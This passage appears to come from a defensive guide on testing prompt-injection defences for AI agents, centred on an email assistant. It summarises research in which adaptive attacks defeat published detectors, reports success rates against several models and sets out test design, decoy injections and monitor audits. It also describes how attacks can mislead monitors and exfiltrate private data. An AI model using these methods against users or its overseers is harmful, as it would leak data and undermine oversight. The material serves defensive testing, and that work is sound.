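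Attackers can turn the update process against the operator by sending false reports. Someone could claim that a competitor's standard invoice contains an injection, hoping that the operator will block the competitor's invoices. Staff can catch a simple lie by trying to reproduce the attack, but the attack will work if the attacker has put a real injection in a copy of the invoice, along with the competitor's web address. Staff should therefore block only the parts that the attack needs to work, and confirm who sent a message before blocking its apparent sender.

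The same risk applies to examples collected automatically. An attacker who sends thousands of harmless messages containing an unusual phrase, and gets the system to label them as attacks, could cause a classifier to block that phrase everywhere. An attacker could also try to get real attacks labelled as harmless. Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat, partly because this makes the system harder to poison. When Choi and colleagues tested their guard with poisoned memory entries, the attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point, though an attacker who knew how the guard chose its entries might do better.

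## Testing whether monitors and updates work

After an update, the operator can replay the reported attack to see whether the new classifier stops it. A pass shows only that the defence handles that wording. Testing against a large set of known attacks has the same weakness, because people wrote those attacks to beat older systems and developers have often trained their defences on similar text. A real attacker targets the current system and keeps changing the text until an attack gets through.

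In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. But software that could revise the attack after each failure eventually succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences. Ten were mainly for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks. Some defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text ("prompt sandwiching"). Others train the model on attacks, add a detector, or rely on something the attacker doesn't know, such as the neutral task in MELON's second run.

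All the attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal values to choose better tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on its own successes.
- Search keeps a pool of promising texts, which a language model rewrites.
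- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest.

The table shows the search attack's results on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
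| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Developers of most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, they reported 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. Meta reported 7.5% for Prompt Guard 2, and MELON's developers reported 0.32% with an added prompt defence. Those two tests used other models, but that does not explain such large gaps. The two jailbreak defences failed against 98% and 100% of attacks.

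As its design suggests, MELON was vulnerable to instructions that applied only during the user's real task. When the search attack had no information about MELON, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B. Given a description of MELON, it began generating such instructions, and its success rate rose to 95%. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. Adding PIGuard to MetaSecAlign didn't help much either. Attacks still succeeded in 64% of scenarios, compared with 61% when PIGuard protected the ordinary Llama model.

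Human contestants did better than the automated search attack. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This exaggerates the gap because it compares many people with a single run of a program. The best contestant among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL, IPIGuard and the tool filter because an agent that plans before reading outside text would defeat most of the chosen attacks by design. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on detectors or trained resistance alone, but not against limiting what a fooled agent can do.

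### What adversarial training changed in Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tests at Google DeepMind. In each test, Gemini read an email or calendar entry containing an attack, in a conversation that also contained a private detail such as a passport number. The attacker had to find one text that would make Gemini send out such details from hundreds of conversations the attacker hadn't seen. In every setting, at least one automated attack found a text that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to create.

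The researchers then tried three automated attacks on eight defences, which gave 24 combinations. They first used attack texts developed against the undefended model, then developed new, adaptive ones against each defence. In 16 of the 24 cases, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defence gave the attacker confusing feedback without being any harder to beat. Testers should therefore try attacks developed on an undefended system as well as adaptive ones.

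For Gemini 2.5, Google generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection, and trained the model on them. On a set of 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 gave a less encouraging result:

| Attack | Email tool, used in training | Calendar tool, kept out of training |
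|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites promising texts (TAP) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Model revises texts using a critic's advice | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Software adds random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average drop was 47 percentage points. Training stopped nearly all the attacks that used random tokens, but the best readable attack on the calendar tool worked almost as well as before. A test with old attacks or only the email tool would have missed this. Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information cut that 94.6% success rate to 6.2%, although such a warning could also stop users from deliberately sharing their own details. Shi and colleagues tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

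### Whether real attackers get as many tries

These tests gave attackers unusual advantages. The search attack received the detector's confidence score after each try, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. An attacker who emails a poisoned invoice to a stranger learns nothing unless the tax documents arrive. Some attacks on Gemini also took more than 12,000 queries, and a provider that monitors its customers might notice an account testing thousands of variants.

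But an attacker often needs far fewer tries. The median was under 50 for every defence in the first table. An attacker could make that many in an afternoon on their own account with the same email assistant, where they would see what the assistant did but probably not the detector's score. They could then send each victim only the finished message. That message might also work on a system it wasn't written for, as the old Gemini attacks did 18% of the time on a model trained to resist them.

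The objection is most convincing for a company's private agent, whose tools and detectors outsiders can't try, and much less convincing for a product that anyone can buy. Attackers of a private agent have to guess, and their success rate may be closer to the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for injections copied from the web.

### How small success rates add up

In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, no model protected by MELON gave in to more than 2.4% of submissions. Contestants still beat MELON, because they could keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

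1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

**Example, with an invented rate of 1% per attempt:**

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

Real attack attempts aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a test by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The match with the 63% in the example is a coincidence. If attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 4.7% would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist nearly everything, so extra attempts on the resistant ones rarely succeed. An operator should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead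 of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

### AgentDojo and its successors

Many of the results in earlier sections come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. AgentDojo pairs ordinary requests with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations and places the attack where outside text normally appears, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary software checks whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or transferring money. This is more reliable than asking a language model whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it directly. If it can't, a failed attack is weak evidence that the defence works.

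Its main weakness is that it comes with fixed attacks, which new defences soon beat. Researchers can run their own attacks in it, as Nasr and colleagues did. *SecPO* (October 2026) uses the fixed attacks on all four sets of tasks and adaptive attacks on 80 combinations. Each attempted injection runs in a fresh copy of the environment, so one attempt can't affect the next.

AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly predictable. AgentDyn, a 2026 extension, has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases set in shopping, GitHub and daily life. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn's tasks as longer, with plans that change along the way and outside text containing instructions that the agent should follow. A defence therefore can't succeed by ignoring every instruction in a document. *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark, classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 requests as fully specified. The others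 leave the agent to work out an action or a detail such as an amount. *AutoDojo* also cites a result for CaMeL on AgentDyn in which no attacks succeeded but the agent completed no tasks.

An agent that does very little can also have a low attack success rate. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo with its default prompt. In the traces, it often put off financial actions when a request lacked details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. They also counted a scenario as broken if any of seven attack wordings worked, which gives a higher figure than averaging the seven. Attack success rates on AgentDojo may therefore not be comparable between papers.

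### Results for current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools. With Astra's safeguards on and 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts and Sol 96.23%. At Astra's 0.21% failure rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

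Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. In browser tests with Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

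The 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5 aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison but 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the tests must have differed. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's comparison, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to fool, but each company published the comparison for its own model.

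Contest attacks are a good test because people wrote them to beat recent models. But a benchmark built from them is fixed, and nobody adapts the attacks to Astra's safeguards. A determined attacker with 15 well-informed attempts would therefore probably exceed 8.5% in the same scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues' contest had live attackers but tested older models.

Attack success rates against earlier Claude models varied widely by setting, so an operator whose agent uses a browser can learn very little from attack tests on coding tasks. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat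 later reported that safeguards cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in a browser with reasoning on.

### Designing a sound test

The operator of the email assistant can't rely on any of these figures, because its tools, prompts and detectors are different. It needs to run its own test, and first decide what to keep out of training. Shi and colleagues' calendar results support holding back whole tools as well as whole families of attacks. The operator should also split its examples by date. If it trains on attacks reported up to June and tests on those from July to September, the result shows how the defence copes with new attacks.

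Testers should attack the complete system, including the software that prepares emails, the detectors, the limits on tools and the approval requests. An attack that fools the model may still fail because a rule blocks the outgoing message. A detector that catches an attack when tested alone may miss it in the full system if the email software shortens the text first. Monitors built on language models also read the attacker's text, which can mislead them, so some test attacks should target the monitor as well as the agent.

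Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers which defences are in place. This saves time and prevents the operator from mistaking secrecy for protection. The operator should also run a test in which attackers have only a customer's access, since the difference between the two results shows how much protection the secrecy adds. The operator should report how many attempts each test allowed, because if testers find nothing, the operator knows only that those people failed within that limit.

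Testers should run each attack many times, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row but less than a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. Staff should also read some of the attacks scored as successes, because automatic scoring can be wrong. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker model learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Automatic checks also made mistakes in the human contest, and judges had to settle appeals.

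Attack success rate is only one of the measurements an operator needs:

| Measure | How to count it for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of scenarios in which fake tax documents reach the attacker within 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Useful work lost | Drop in correctly completed requests, with and without an attack present |
| False alarms | Harmless live sessions that the system flags or interrupts |
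| Time to detection | Time from opening the poisoned email to the alert, plus the share of attacks that never cause one |
| Time to a fix | Time from the first report until every user has protection |

Time to detection can be misleading if it is measured only over detected attacks. If a monitor raises alerts within two seconds for half the attacks and misses the other half, the median is still two seconds or less. The operator should also report how many alerts came before the documents were stolen, because a later alert can help investigate the theft but not prevent it.

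The measured time to a fix depends on which events mark its start and end. Cline removed its bug-report system 30 minutes after Khan's public post, but did not revoke the exposed key until 47 days after his private report. The second figure is more useful because the attacker could use the key until it was revoked.

### Planting harmless injections

A test before release can't show whether monitoring still works three months later. For example, a change to the software that converts attachments might cause the classifier to receive blank text. The classifier would then flag nothing, and the dashboard would look as if there were no attacks.

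To catch such failures, the operator can send harmless test injections through the live system. Staff send decoy mailboxes invoices that contain hidden instructions to forward a fake document to an address the operator controls. The detectors shouldn't be able to recognise the mailboxes or the address. The operator records the tests in a separate list that only a few staff can read, so that nobody investigates them as real attacks or adds them to the training data by mistake.

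Staff can use each planted email to check whether the trace kept the hidden text, whether a detector flagged it, whether the software held the message and how long an analyst took to respond. If the system catches 180 of 200 planted injections, the true positive rate for attacks of that kind is about 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. The rate for real attacks could be much lower, because staff can plant only attacks they have thought of. A sudden fall from 90% to 40% is still a clear sign that something has broken. Varying the wording and timing of the planted emails prevents staff and detectors from learning what a test looks like.

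### Replaying old attacks

The operator should rerun its permanent collection of confirmed attacks after any change to the model, system prompt, tools or detectors. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Staff should run each attack perhaps 20 times in an isolated mailbox, because a single run can't show that the attack's success rate has risen from 5% to 30%.

Replaying old attacks is good at finding weaknesses that have returned, but the results become less informative as the attacks age. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. The operator can keep old attacks useful by having software rewrite those that fail and try the new versions. The operator should report the rewritten attacks separately, so that a rise in their success rate doesn't look like a fault in the latest update.

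### Auditing sessions that raised no alert

Planted and replayed attacks don't show which real attacks the detectors miss. Finding those requires reviewing unflagged sessions, and random sampling is a poor way to choose which ones to review. In the earlier example, with 10 attacks in a million daily sessions and a detector that catches 95% of attacks, one attack gets through every two days. An analyst who read 1,000 random unflagged sessions would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a missed attack. Even if all 1,000 were harmless, there could still be up to about 3,000 missed attacks a day.

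A targeted audit is more likely to find missed attacks than a random one. The operator can take the unflagged sessions in which the assistant read a stranger's email and then sent, paid or deleted something, and run a slower detector on them that uses different evidence. Analysts then read the highest-scoring sessions. They can also use complaints from users and newly published attacks to choose other sessions to check. Each missed attack they find is worth adding to the replay collection, but the number found is only a minimum for the number missed. Analysts should still read a few random sessions each week, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of attack that someone thought to look for.
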